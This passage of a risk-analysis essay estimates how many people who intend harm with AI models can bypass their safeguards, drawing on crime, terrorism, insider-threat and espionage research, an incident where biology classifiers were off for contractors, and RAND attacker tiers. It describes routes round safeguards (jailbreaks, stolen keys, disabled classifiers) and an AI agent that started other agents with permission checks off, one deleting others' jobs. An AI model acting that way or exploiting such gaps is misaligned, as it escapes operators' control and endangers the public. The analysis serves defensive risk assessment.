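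A developer could instead draw a random sample of its accounts and have one team judge intent while another separately judges bypass skill, since a reviewer who sees a clever bypass may assume the worst about the person. Even then, small errors in judging intent could hide a real difference. Take the earlier invented example of a million users, in which 5% of the 1,000 malicious users are skilled and 1% of everyone else is. If reviewers spot every malicious user but wrongly label just 1% of the harmless ones, they will have 10,990 supposed misusers, of whom 9,990 are harmless. Only about 1.4% of that group will be skilled, compared with 1% of other users, so the fivefold difference will have almost disappeared.

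The most practical design would start with people whose crimes came to light in some other way. Epidemiologists study rare diseases like this, by comparing people who are already ill with similar people who are not. Researchers could take 500 people convicted of online fraud and 5,000 comparable people with no such record. With permission or legal authority, they could examine devices and chat histories to see who had tried to bypass safeguards, who had succeeded, and who had found the method themselves. If 5% of the fraudsters and 1% of the others had bypass skill, the researchers would expect to find 25 skilled people among the fraudsters and 50 in the comparison group. If the rate were 1% in both groups, they would expect only five skilled fraudsters, and a study of this size could easily detect the difference.

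Such a study would miss criminals who were never caught, and clever criminals may be better at avoiding conviction. But it would avoid the main weakness of the banned-account data, which is that they depend on an AI developer noticing the misuse. It could work for fraud and probably for hacking. There are far too few biological attackers to study this way, so an estimate of how many have the necessary skill has to rely on evidence from other crimes.

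## Skill and harmful intent in crime, hacking and terrorism

If people who want to do harm are generally less able than others, they are probably also worse at getting past safeguards. Criminologists, psychologists and terrorism researchers have looked for a link between ability and harmful intent for decades, and their findings vary widely with the kind of harm.

### Violent crime and callous personalities

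The best evidence of a negative link comes from Sweden, where almost every young man used to take an intelligence test before military service. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012, *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...*) matched the scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 to court records up to 2009. Among the full brothers in the data, 6.6% had a violent conviction. On a nine-point scale with a mean of about 5, the convicted men averaged 3.9 and the others 5.2, a gap of 0.72 standard deviations. Frisell and colleagues' model implies that roughly 20% of the men with the lowest score had a violent conviction, compared with about 1% of those with the highest.

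Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and home-town size barely changed the result. Comparing brothers cut the regression coefficient from −0.19 to −0.10, partly because errors in the test scores matter more in such comparisons. Frisell and colleagues concluded that family background explains some, but not most, of the link.

They also thought that less able offenders were probably easier to identify and convict, which would exaggerate the link. Their data are also a poor guide to people who would use a model to build a weapon, which takes weeks of persistent work. The data covered assaults, threats and robberies, many of which take little planning.

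Psychologists have studied whether callous and manipulative people are more intelligent than others. They often measure the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends). *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) pooled 48 samples with 10,313 participants, nearly all in the United States and Canada. It tested the "evil genius" hypothesis, that clever people are more likely to have these traits because they can get away with more, and the "compensatory" hypothesis, that less clever people manipulate others because they can't succeed by other means. The traits' average correlations with intelligence ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, which supported neither hypothesis.

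Michels's *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (2022), a later meta-analysis of 143 studies, found much the same. Its correlations between intelligence and the dark triad traits ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, according to the psychology website Clearer Thinking. In its own sample of 701 people, Clearer Thinking found somewhat stronger negative correlations (−0.20 for narcissism and −0.24 for sadism).

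O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, so their samples probably contained few of the most harmful people. They also suspected that moderately manipulative people might be cleverer than average and extremely manipulative people less clever, a pattern that an average correlation near zero would hide. Still, callous people seem about as likely as anyone else to be clever. The low scores of convicted men may therefore reflect impulsiveness and getting caught more than ill will.

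### Engineers among violent Islamists

In one group of terrorists, Islamists, technical training and harmful intent are clearly positively linked. For years the evidence was mostly a list of famous terrorists with technical training. *Engineers of Jihad* (2018), a book review in Middle East Quarterly, mentions the 9/11 hijacker Muhammad Atta and Khalid Sheikh Muhammad, who ran the operation. Cherif (2016), who reviewed the same book, called the connection between Islamism and engineering an urban legend that the book put in context.

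The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog found in *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009) that engineers were three to four times as common among violent Islamists with degrees as among university students in Islamic countries. According to Carnegie's *Engineers of Jihad* (2009), a summary of a talk by Hertog, members of radical Islamist groups were four times as likely as the general population to have a higher education. About 44% of those whose subject was known had studied engineering.

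Missing records of what members studied could affect the result, but probably not enough to remove the excess of engineers. Suppose the subject is known for 200 of 300 members with degrees, and 88 of those 200 (44%) are engineers. Even if none of the other 100 studied engineering, engineers would still make up 29% of the 300. If 44% is three to four times the expected share, the expected share is about 11–15%, so 29% would still be roughly double.

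The pattern does not hold for terrorists in general. In an earlier working paper, Gambetta and Hertog reported that graduates were not over-represented in Islamist groups in Western countries, though engineers were over-represented among those graduates. Left-wing extremist groups had almost no engineers, and their 2016 book adds that students of the social sciences and humanities were prominent in these groups. The evidence on the far right is less clear. In the working paper, Gambetta and Hertog described engineers as present but not over-represented, while Hertog said in his talk that their numbers were high, though lower than among Islamists.

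Gambetta and Hertog considered four explanations for the excess of engineers. It might have begun by chance and grown as engineers recruited their friends. Groups might have sought out engineers for their technical skills. Engineers might tend to have a mindset that fits Islamism, or they might have been especially angry because Islamic countries trained many of them and then offered them poor careers. Gambetta and Hertog favoured a combination of mindset and poor careers. Careers alone would not easily explain the excess in Western countries.

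Recruitment for skill is unlikely to be the main cause, because left-wing groups also made bombs and had hardly any engineers. It would have been the most worrying explanation for AI developers, since it would mean that malicious groups recruit people with the abilities they lack.

A critical review of *Engineers of Jihad* in *Reading Religion* praised the data but objected that Gambetta and Hertog had sidestepped the relationship between jihad and Islam. If that criticism is right, their explanation is incomplete, but their count of engineers is still valid. An engineering degree is not the same as the skill needed to bypass AI safeguards, and nearly all engineers are harmless. But the share of misusers who have that skill could plausibly be several times higher in one extremist movement than in another.

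### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, recruited people for their skills. It began as a yoga studio in the 1980s and came to believe it should bring about the end of the world. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, put its assets at about $1 billion. The cult attracted science graduates from leading Japanese universities and targeted people with unusual skills in the armed forces, the police and industry. Its "science and technology ministry" reportedly had more than 300 members.

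Most of what is known about the cult's weapons work comes from a study by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues. They interviewed and corresponded with former cult leaders, according to CNAS (2011), which published the study. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on that study, which he worked on in its early stages. He writes that the cult made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. Members sprayed it from trucks near two US naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament, and apparently nobody fell ill. One member fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. The cult then turned to anthrax, again without any known human casualties. Bleek thinks the most likely reason is that the cult never had a dangerous strain of either organism.

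The same cult succeeded in making sarin, a nerve agent. Its attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). In that piece, Danzig attributes the difference partly to the kind of knowledge required. He says a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe, but "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab".

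Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had done doctoral studies in virology, so a general measure of skill, such as education, would have rated him highly. But the cult was trying to grow bacteria, and he was not a bacteriologist. Masami Tsuchiya, who reportedly led the production of sarin, had a master's degree in organic chemistry, which was much closer to what his task required. General ability doesn't guarantee success at a specific task. For the same reason, misusers could have low general ability on average and still have the skill to bypass AI safeguards.

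The cult's recruiting also had limits. Its scientists were mostly young and inexperienced, and it tried and failed to hire Russian chemical weapons engineers in 1994. Still, recruiting gave the cult more technical ability than a random sample of people who wanted to end the world would have had. Many members joined for spiritual reasons and learned of the violence later, if at all. Bleek writes that roughly a dozen people in the inner circle personally carried out the crimes, while others staffed the weapons plants, often without knowing what they were helping to make. A group can therefore use the skills of people who do not share its intentions.

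Researchers disagree about why Aum failed. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001), Rosenau argued that a deadly biological attack may be much harder than people often suppose, since the cult failed despite having money, dedicated staff and strong motivation. Bleek agrees that such an attack is harder than many accounts suggest, but thinks bungling was as much to blame as the difficulty, so a more competent group might do better. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the failure to fantastical thinking, the constraints of the cult's ideology and a capricious leadership. Danzig's team also found that senior members exaggerated their progress to please Shoko Asahara, the cult's leader.

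These explanations suggest why extreme intent might go with poor performance. A group that believes it must start the apocalypse may also be bad at checking its results, and members who fear their leader are unlikely to report failures. This is probably the best argument from terrorism for a negative link between skill and harmful intent. Other groups provide some support for it. Daly, Parachini and Rosenau (2005), in *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor*, found that even sophisticated terrorists looking for nuclear material had fallen for scams. Misusers who shop for jailbreaks on criminal forums could easily be scammed too.

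But the number of cases is tiny, and Bleek warns against generalising from a group as strange as Aum. The cult also kept trying for years. It failed with botulinum toxin in 1990 but killed people with sarin four years later, so anyone judging it by its early record would have badly underestimated it. According to Fox News' *Study*, Danzig compared terrorists' attempts at such weapons to Russian roulette, in which a group can fire many blanks before it reaches a loaded chamber.

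### Hackers and ready-made tools

Computer crime resembles jailbreaking more than making nerve gas does, and its offenders differ from violent ones. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (2022), a review of the research, found that cybercriminals were more likely to be young and male, to have entered or finished higher education, and to have low self-control. The education finding is contrary to the Swedish pattern. However, many of the studies asked students or other young people about minor offences, so they are weak evidence about technically sophisticated attackers.

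Police records don't solve this problem. *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course* (Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues, 2018) compared 870 adults suspected of cybercrime in the Netherlands with more than a million suspected of traditional crimes, but the records could not reliably separate advanced attacks from simple ones. Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues note that a person can hack an email account just by guessing the password.

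Curiosity is as prominent a motive among hackers as among the jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed. ITPro's *Why young hackers turn to crime (it's not for money)* reports that Britain's National Crime Agency found money was not the main reason young people took up hacking. The average age of suspects in the agency's cybercrime cases was 17, compared with 37 for drugs and 39 for economic crime. Many had started on websites about cheating in video games.

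It is harder to predict from someone's motives what sort of hacker they will become. *Exploiting the digital frontier* surveyed 120 people recruited through hacking websites and tested whether particular motives went with particular types of hacker. None of its hypotheses about specific types was fully supported.

Skill may lead people away from crime. In a summary of her research for CEP, a European probation organisation, Weulen Kranenbarg suggested that more skilled offenders may behave more rationally and be able to consider responsible ways of handling a weakness they find. She recommended helping offenders find jobs that use their skills. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) write in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that competition from the legitimate technology industry draws skilled people away from cybercrime.

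This would produce a negative link between skill and crime only where good legal jobs exist and people want money or interesting work. The engineers Gambetta and Hertog studied may show what happens when those jobs are missing. A better salary would do little to deter someone intent on mass murder.

Most cybercriminals need little skill because they can rely on other people's skills. Hughes and colleagues describe how, in the 1980s, a small number of fairly skilled people built their own tools and broke into networks. In the 1990s, novices known as "skids" began using tools they barely understood. Toolmakers then found that their customers needed help, and that selling the whole attack as a service was more profitable. Some of this work is now so standardised that poorly paid staff with almost no technical skill can do it.

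People with some money or the right acquaintances can fill gaps in their knowledge. *When do they offend together*, a Dutch survey in which 164 offenders reported 466 crimes, found that most preferred to work alone. For cybercrime, though, the results suggested that limited IT knowledge may lead offenders to seek partners with strong skills.

AI appears to have changed this less than one might expect, at least until mid-2026. Hughes and colleagues sampled 97,895 discussion threads, dated November 2022 to December 2025, from an archive of more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums and chat channels. They analysed about 3,200 of the threads closely and later added material up to July 2026. Beginners got little from AI coding tools, since ready-made scripts already did what they wanted. Use of the tools had spread by 2026, but it mostly benefited people who were already skilled. Participants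 showed plenty of interest in models advertised as jailbroken but said very little about whether the models were useful.

These findings do not fit easily with Anthropic's data on banned accounts, which suggested that people with little skill were moving into riskier attacks. The two sources cover different people. Hughes and colleagues studied the criminal underground and left out serious organised crime and states, while Anthropic's analysts saw only users of its own models. People on forums may also keep their best methods to themselves. And the forum data end before September 2026, when, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, AI-assisted attacks began to rise.

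### From weapons and hacking to bypass skill

Aum's failure is better evidence about building weapons than about bypassing safeguards. Learning to grow dangerous bacteria takes years of supervised laboratory work, and a mistake may go unnoticed for weeks. The people who finished Anthropic's public challenge needed about 50 hours, and a jailbreaker can see immediately whether the model refuses and try again. Someone determined to misuse a model could therefore learn to bypass its safeguards with far less time and effort than Endo would have needed to become a bacteriologist.

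It is also easier to hire someone to write a jailbreak than to hire a weapons scientist. A cult has to find a scientist who will keep quiet and probably move to its laboratory, while someone who wants a jailbreak can hire a stranger online who never learns what it is for. Aum probably wouldn't have needed to hire anyone, because its spokesman, Fumihiro Joyu, had a master's degree in artificial intelligence, according to the Senate staff, and the cult ran its own computer shops.

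It is also uncertain how closely bypass skill follows general ability. Untrained participants in Yu and colleagues' user study did reasonably well at bypassing safeguards. Classifier guards take far more time to bypass, so patience may matter as much as intelligence. That could help defenders, because people with low self-control are unlikely to spend 50 hours on a task that keeps failing. But it would help less against biological weapons, because the people who might finish one are already unusually persistent.

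The Swedish result therefore gives little support to the claim that misusers are less likely than others to have bypass skill. That claim may hold for impulsive offenders, who pose little catastrophic risk. For planned attacks the evidence is mixed, and Aum's failure is reassuring mainly because it suggests that someone who gets past a model's safeguards may still fail to carry out an attack.

### Why averages say little about extreme cases

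Even a clear gap in average ability would not be enough to work out how many skilled misusers there are. Suppose bypass skill follows a bell curve in the general population and only the top 1% can defeat a particular safeguard. The table shows how many of 1,000 misusers could defeat it under different invented assumptions. The gap of 0.7 standard deviations is close to the one among Swedish full brothers, and the gap of 0.21 assumes that bypass skill correlates with general ability at only 0.3.

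| Misusers' average, in standard deviations below the general average | Spread of misusers' skill, compared with the general population | Skilled people per 1,000 misusers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | same | 10 |
| 0.21 | same | 5.6 |
| 0.7 | 10% narrower | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | same | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 20% wider | 5.8 |
| 0.7 | 40% wider | 15 |

Even with misusers' average fixed at 0.7 below everyone else's, the number of skilled misusers varies from 0.4 to 15. In the last row, misusers are on average much less able than other people but more likely to defeat the safeguard. The scores of the convicted Swedes were slightly less spread out than those of other men, which favours the lower figures for ordinary violent crime. Misusers of AI are probably a more mixed group, since they include teenage vandals, fraudsters, trained extremists and spies.

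A few exceptional people hardly affect a large group's average. If 990 of the 1,000 misusers were 0.7 standard deviations below the general average and the other ten were trained specialists three standard deviations above it, the specialists would raise the group's average by only about 0.04. A survey would almost certainly miss that difference. But the specialists would raise the expected number of skilled misusers from about one to about eleven, and a single organisation that recruited as Aum did could bring all ten together.

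## What insider cases show about skilled people with trusted access

Organisations that run power grids, keep state secrets or study dangerous germs have to employ people who could do enormous damage. They check these people before hiring them, and almost none of them ever do any harm. These insiders are a useful test of the assumption that skill goes with harmful intent, because almost all of them have the ability and access to do damage. The danger comes from the few who also have harmful intent or develop it later.

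### Sabotage and espionage

In the early 2000s the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, studied people who had sabotaged their employers' computer systems. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) traced each case back from the damage to when the person first had the idea. Most of the attackers in the 49 incidents were disgruntled former employees, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Secret Service, CERT Analyze Insider Computer Sabotage* (2005).

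In one case, a system administrator at a defence manufacturer resented his shrinking role. He moved the company's production software onto a single server and bullied a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. After the company fired him, code he had hidden earlier deleted the software. The damage came to more than $10 million, and about 80 people lost their jobs.

Almost all the saboteurs had received administrator or other privileged access when they joined, according to FCW's *Revenge of the nerds* (2005). That would put P(S | M) among these insiders close to one, the opposite of what the assumption predicts. But known cases overrepresent people with privileged access, because a clerk with a grudge and no special access can seldom do enough damage to end up in a court record. Suppose 1,000 employees want revenge and 100 of them are administrators. If 30% of the administrators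 and 1% of the others cause an incident that becomes public, there will be 30 administrators and nine other people on record. Administrators would then make up 77% of known saboteurs but only 10% of the people who wanted revenge.

Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, used open sources to describe 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offences. Among the 67 who began in 1990 or later, money was a motive for 28% and divided loyalties for 22%, and 68% received no payment. Three-quarters of this group passed on information, and the authorities stopped the rest before they could.

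Both collections leave out people who were never found. Keeney and colleagues drew their 1996–2002 cases from news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and warned that employers often keep such incidents quiet for fear of bad publicity. They also excluded insiders who mainly wanted money or information. Herbig's data are probably least complete for the most recent spies, because spying can take decades to come to light. John Walker, a navy radioman, had been spying for 20 years before his arrest in 1985, which helped prompt the research programme behind the database.

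### Intent that forms after vetting

Vetting can only find intent that already exists. According to *A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014), a spy occasionally applies for the job already intending to spy and hides it, but more commonly the person is trustworthy when hired and later runs into circumstances that make spying seem reasonable or even attractive.

It is hard to put a number on "more commonly". Of Herbig's 67 recent offenders, 60% volunteered and 40% were recruited, but a volunteer may have decided to spy before taking the job or ten years afterwards. A growing share never held a security clearance, so they can't be sorted by whether their intent came before or after vetting. Taylor and Snow (2010) listed 139 Americans charged with spying but deliberately excluded moles, the foreign agents who get themselves hired in order to spy, so anyone using that list would underestimate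 how often intent comes first.

The sabotage cases are clearer on this point. A bad event at work set off most of the attacks, and by then the attackers already had access. One application developer lost his job just before Christmas and attacked his former employer's network three weeks later. A city employee deleted files the day before a rival started the job he had wanted. A background check at hiring could not have found either plan.

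Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, collected failures of this kind in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). In one case, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards killed her in October 1984, less than five months after the Indian army had stormed the Sikhs' holiest temple. Bunn and Sagan warn managers not to rely on background checks to solve the problem or expect colleagues to report warning signs. They also wrote that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Because they chose cases in which security had failed, the guide is good evidence of how trusted people go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

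### Errors and missing denominators

Many insider incidents involve no malice. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that insiders were involved in 35% of breaches, but 73% of those were errors, such as sending data to the wrong person. In the rest, about 9% of all breaches, an insider did something worse than make a mistake, though some of those people were probably only ignoring an inconvenient rule.

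It can be impossible to establish afterwards whether harm was intended. rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions caused the agent to start others with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but this can't be checked because nobody was monitoring the employee's use of AI or the agents' activity. The company has since said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running weakly protected agents.

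Even a complete list of malicious insiders wouldn't show how common they are without a count of all the insiders who could have offended. In a 2004 survey that Keeney and colleagues cite, 29% of the security executives who could tell where attacks came from reported at least one insider attack. That figure is a share of organisations, so a bank with 50,000 employees and one malicious administrator counts the same as a firm of 50 with one.

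Herbig's 67 offenders over 26 years give a rough rate of espionage, about 2.6 cases a year. If four million Americans held security clearances in a typical year, which is close to official counts from the mid-2010s, that is one case a year for every 1.5 million cleared people. The true rate is probably higher, because the count leaves out spies who were never caught, although it also includes some people who had no clearance. If the authorities caught only one spy in ten, the rate would be about one in 150,000 a year. At either rate, nearly everyone with access is harmless, but the few exceptions did damage that Herbig describes as grave.

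### The anthrax letters

The most relevant insider case for biological weapons is one of the most disputed. In the weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent the letters alone. He was a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for two decades at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010.

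Part of that evidence was genetic. The spores in the letters contained several unusual variants, and investigators looked for them in samples from laboratories that held the strain. The matches led them to a flask that Ivins had created and maintained. The rest of the case was circumstantial, including his late nights alone in the laboratory before the mailings and what the FBI considered an attempt to mislead it with a false sample.

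In 2011 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the science and found it weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores had come from. The genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from Ivins's flask, but the same variants might have arisen independently elsewhere. The committee did not review the other evidence or give an opinion on whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI replied that it had never relied on the science alone.

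If the FBI was right, one vetted specialist killed people with a few grams of anthrax powder, after Aum Shinrikyo had failed to kill anyone with anthrax despite a large budget and years of effort. He would also have seemed an unlikely suspect, because he had helped the FBI analyse the letters. In 2011, a panel of behavioural experts that reviewed his psychiatric records concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a clearance. If the panel was right, the vetting failed at the start, and his case is not a clear example of intent that formed after he was cleared.

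Even if the FBI was wrong about Ivins, the attacker was most likely another skilled person with access, because few people outside specialised laboratories could have made such pure material from that strain. The case shows that an expert insider can carry out an attack. But it is one case in several decades, during which thousands of people worked with dangerous germs, so it doesn't help in estimating how many insiders would do the same.

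### Eleven months without the biology classifiers

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a mistake that allows a rough test on a much larger group. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use caused the mistake. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of what would have been blocked, so nobody noticed.

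The vendors that employed these people had vetted them only lightly. Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have stopped even "CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its first category of chemical and biological risk, which covers individuals and small groups with limited resources. It added that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

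Anthropic then had one of its models search every message contractors had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

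The classifiers weren't running for the contractors, so they needed no skill to get past them, and the result is evidence only about intent. If large numbers of people wanted this kind of help and lacked only the skill to bypass safeguards, some should have turned up among the 50,000 contractors, who didn't need that skill. If one in 1,000 contractors were malicious, as in the invented example at the start, there would have been about 50 misusers, and a reasonably good search would almost certainly have found at least one.

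The better the search, the more the result rules out. The table gives the largest number of misusers for which a search would have at least a 5% chance of finding none.

| Chance of catching each misuser | Misusers who could all have escaped notice | Share of 50,000 contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 50% | 4 | 1 in 12,500 |
| 10% | 28 | about 1 in 1,800 |
| 2% | 148 | about 1 in 340 |

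The search may not belong in the top rows. A contractor who wanted to misuse the model would have had the best cover in red-teaming, where asking for dangerous information is the job. That is also where staff read only a sample of the transcripts. If the 30 they read came from the 378 that the model had flagged, and someone with a real plan to misuse the model wrote ten of the 378, there is about a 43% chance that staff missed all ten. Anthropic's own teams wrote most of the other flagged transcripts, and insider cases are a reason not to dismiss those because of who wrote them.

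Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the risk of an attack, partly because most of the conversations were short. But the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so a patient person could have spread a project over many short conversations. Anthropic plans to keep data for 30 days because of the same worry.

The result is also consistent with both a very low base rate and an extremely low one. If one person in 100,000 wanted to build a biological weapon, a group of 50,000 would contain no such person about 61% of the time. If it were one in ten million, the group would contain none 99.5% of the time. But the first rate implies 100 times as many misusers among the general public as the second. Contractors who didn't know that the classifiers were off also had no particular reason to attempt misuse. And because no skill was needed, the result has no bearing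 on P(S | M).

In a smaller incident on the same platforms, a few contractors did break the rules, exploiting a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and shut it off within 90 minutes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that anyone had used the access for biological weapons and worried more about people copying the model's abilities. He also wrote that if somebody told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had used a version of the model without them, rather than a jailbreak.

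That seems right, and it is a problem for estimates based on bypass skill. The largest known failure of these safeguards came from an honest mistake by trusted staff, and it let through far more traffic than any jailbreak Anthropic has reported. Anthropic concluded that other similar gaps were more likely than it had thought.

### Exemptions for vetted users

Virologists and vaccine developers have legitimate reasons to ask questions that a classifier would block, so Anthropic exempts such users after vetting them by hand. It controls access to hacking ability in a similar way. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer requests blocked, and Anthropic offers it by invitation to organisations that protect important software. Outside groups that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must commit to a set of security practices.

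Users who are exempt from safeguards don't need the skill to bypass them, so the developer relies entirely on its judgement of the person. That judgement is probably good at keeping out impostors and less good at predicting who will change. Suppose 10,000 people apply for exemptions and one of them already plans to do harm. If vetting catches such a person 90% of the time, the expected number who get through is 0.1. Now suppose that each year one exempt user in 50,000 develops harmful intent. Over five years, that adds one expected case, ten times as many as got past the vetting. Halving the number who get past vetting would only reduce the five-year total from 1.1 to 1.05, while repeated checks and continued monitoring could reduce it a lot.

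The people with the strongest case for an exemption from safeguards could also do the most with it. Someone in Ivins's job, with decades of vaccine work and the backing of a government laboratory, would be an ideal applicant. He might gain less from a model than a beginner would, but newer models are more likely to help with things that even an expert can't do alone.

Refusing all exemptions would hinder research and give the scientists who were refused a reason to look for jailbreaks. That would put more methods into circulation and make misusers harder to pick out. A narrow exemption that covers one project, keeps full records and expires seems better than refusing all exemptions or granting broad ones. It would also have limited the contractor gap, where one setting removed both the blocking and the records for 50,000 people.

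Employees are a harder problem because some of them could in principle steal the model, and anyone with a copy could remove every safeguard. Anthropic's controls include requiring two people to approve access to the model files. According to rud.is, Anthropic does not claim that its current protections would stop a sophisticated insider, and it says that no other leading developer could stop one either.

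### How far insiders resemble anonymous finders

People who look for jailbreaks differ from insiders in ways that push in different directions. Employers screen insiders, however imperfectly, and turn away some people with criminal records or extremist ties. Nobody screens a person who opens an account under a false name. Harmful intent is therefore probably more common among anonymous finders than among people with clearances, and the insider record makes finders look safer than they are. The same goes for deterrence. An insider's employer knows who he is and often records what he does, and he could lose his career as well as his freedom. A finder with a borrowed account risks mainly the account. (Approved bounty participants, who give their names and sign an agreement, are closer to insiders in this respect.)

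But employment also creates grievances, which can motivate misuse. Most of the sabotage cases began with a dismissal, a demotion or a quarrel at work. A hobbyist who tests chatbots has no manager to take revenge on, so this trigger hardly applies to finders.

Insiders also get their access as part of the job, while a finder has to work for it. That work keeps out people who act on a sudden impulse, as many of the saboteurs may have done, but it does much less to stop someone who has planned an attack for months. Insiders often have access to the dangerous thing itself, too. Whoever mailed the anthrax letters had spores, whereas a jailbreak provides only information. One malicious insider is therefore probably more dangerous than one malicious finder with the same training.

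The difference in group size may matter more than any of these. At one known offender per 1.5 million people a year, a group of 50,000 contractors would produce a case about once in 30 years, while a service with 500 million users would produce more than 300 a year. The second figure is not a forecast of biological attacks, because far fewer people want to release a disease than to pass on a secret. But a developer reassured by the clean record of 50,000 screened workers is applying it to an unscreened population thousands of times larger.

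## Attacker tiers and the weight of the assumption in a risk estimate

Attackers of a service open to hundreds of millions of people can range from teenagers with a free weekend to intelligence agencies. Risk analysts usually sort them into capability tiers based on skill, money, time and access. A tier describes what an attacker could do. The analyst still has to estimate how many people in it want to do harm, and how many of those can get past an AI model's safeguards.

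### Five levels of attacker

The research organisation RAND set out five such tiers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on preventing the theft of AI models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) used them again in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which deals with the theft of research ideas. Each tier is an "operational capacity" level, or OC:

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical operators |
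|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
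| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

Each level includes the abilities of those below it. RAND acknowledged that a single scale was a simplification, and OC3 is the most mixed level. It includes both a disgruntled employee and a ten-person gang because defending against either takes a similar investment.

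RAND asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method of attack would be at each level. Each score describes a single operation, and RAND pointed out that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of operations. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The number of attempts depends on how many people intend to attack, which the levels don't cover.

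The scores already partly reflect attackers' willingness, because they allow for attackers who would be put off by the cost or the risk. An analyst who multiplied the scores by a separate estimate of willingness would count part of it twice.

Anthropic uses two tiers of attacker for chemical and biological weapons. The first is individuals and small groups with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who might use a model to make a known weapon. The second is moderately resourced teams, such as those with expert backing, who might use one to develop a new weapon. In February 2026 the company rated the risk from the first tier "very low but not negligible" and the risk from the second low, with substantial uncertainty.

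Anthropic's case for the second tier rested on its judgment that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet give well-resourced teams useful help with new weapons. The difficulty of bypassing safeguards therefore mattered little to that part of the argument. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, and by August it had updated its threshold for this risk. Once a model can help expert teams, the developer has to work out how many of them could get past its safeguards, which it can't do from evidence about beginners.

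Better models also change what each tier can do. RAND defines its levels by people and money, so a hacker whose model does the work of nine colleagues might have OC3 abilities on an OC2 budget. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a monitoring method in use since June revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so earlier counts of attempts in each tier are probably too low.

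### One person in two tiers

Bypass skill and weapons skill are separate, so the same person can be in a different tier for each. A microbiologist in a state weapons programme would rank near the top for biology but might never have tried to jailbreak a model. A professional hacker might be good at jailbreaking but know little biology, and so would have more to gain from a model's help with biology.

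RAND's levels describe hacking operations, so they fit other tasks only roughly. For example, the "novice" in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues can have almost $30,000 to spend, nearly three times the OC2 budget, and still know less about computers than an OC1 hobbyist.

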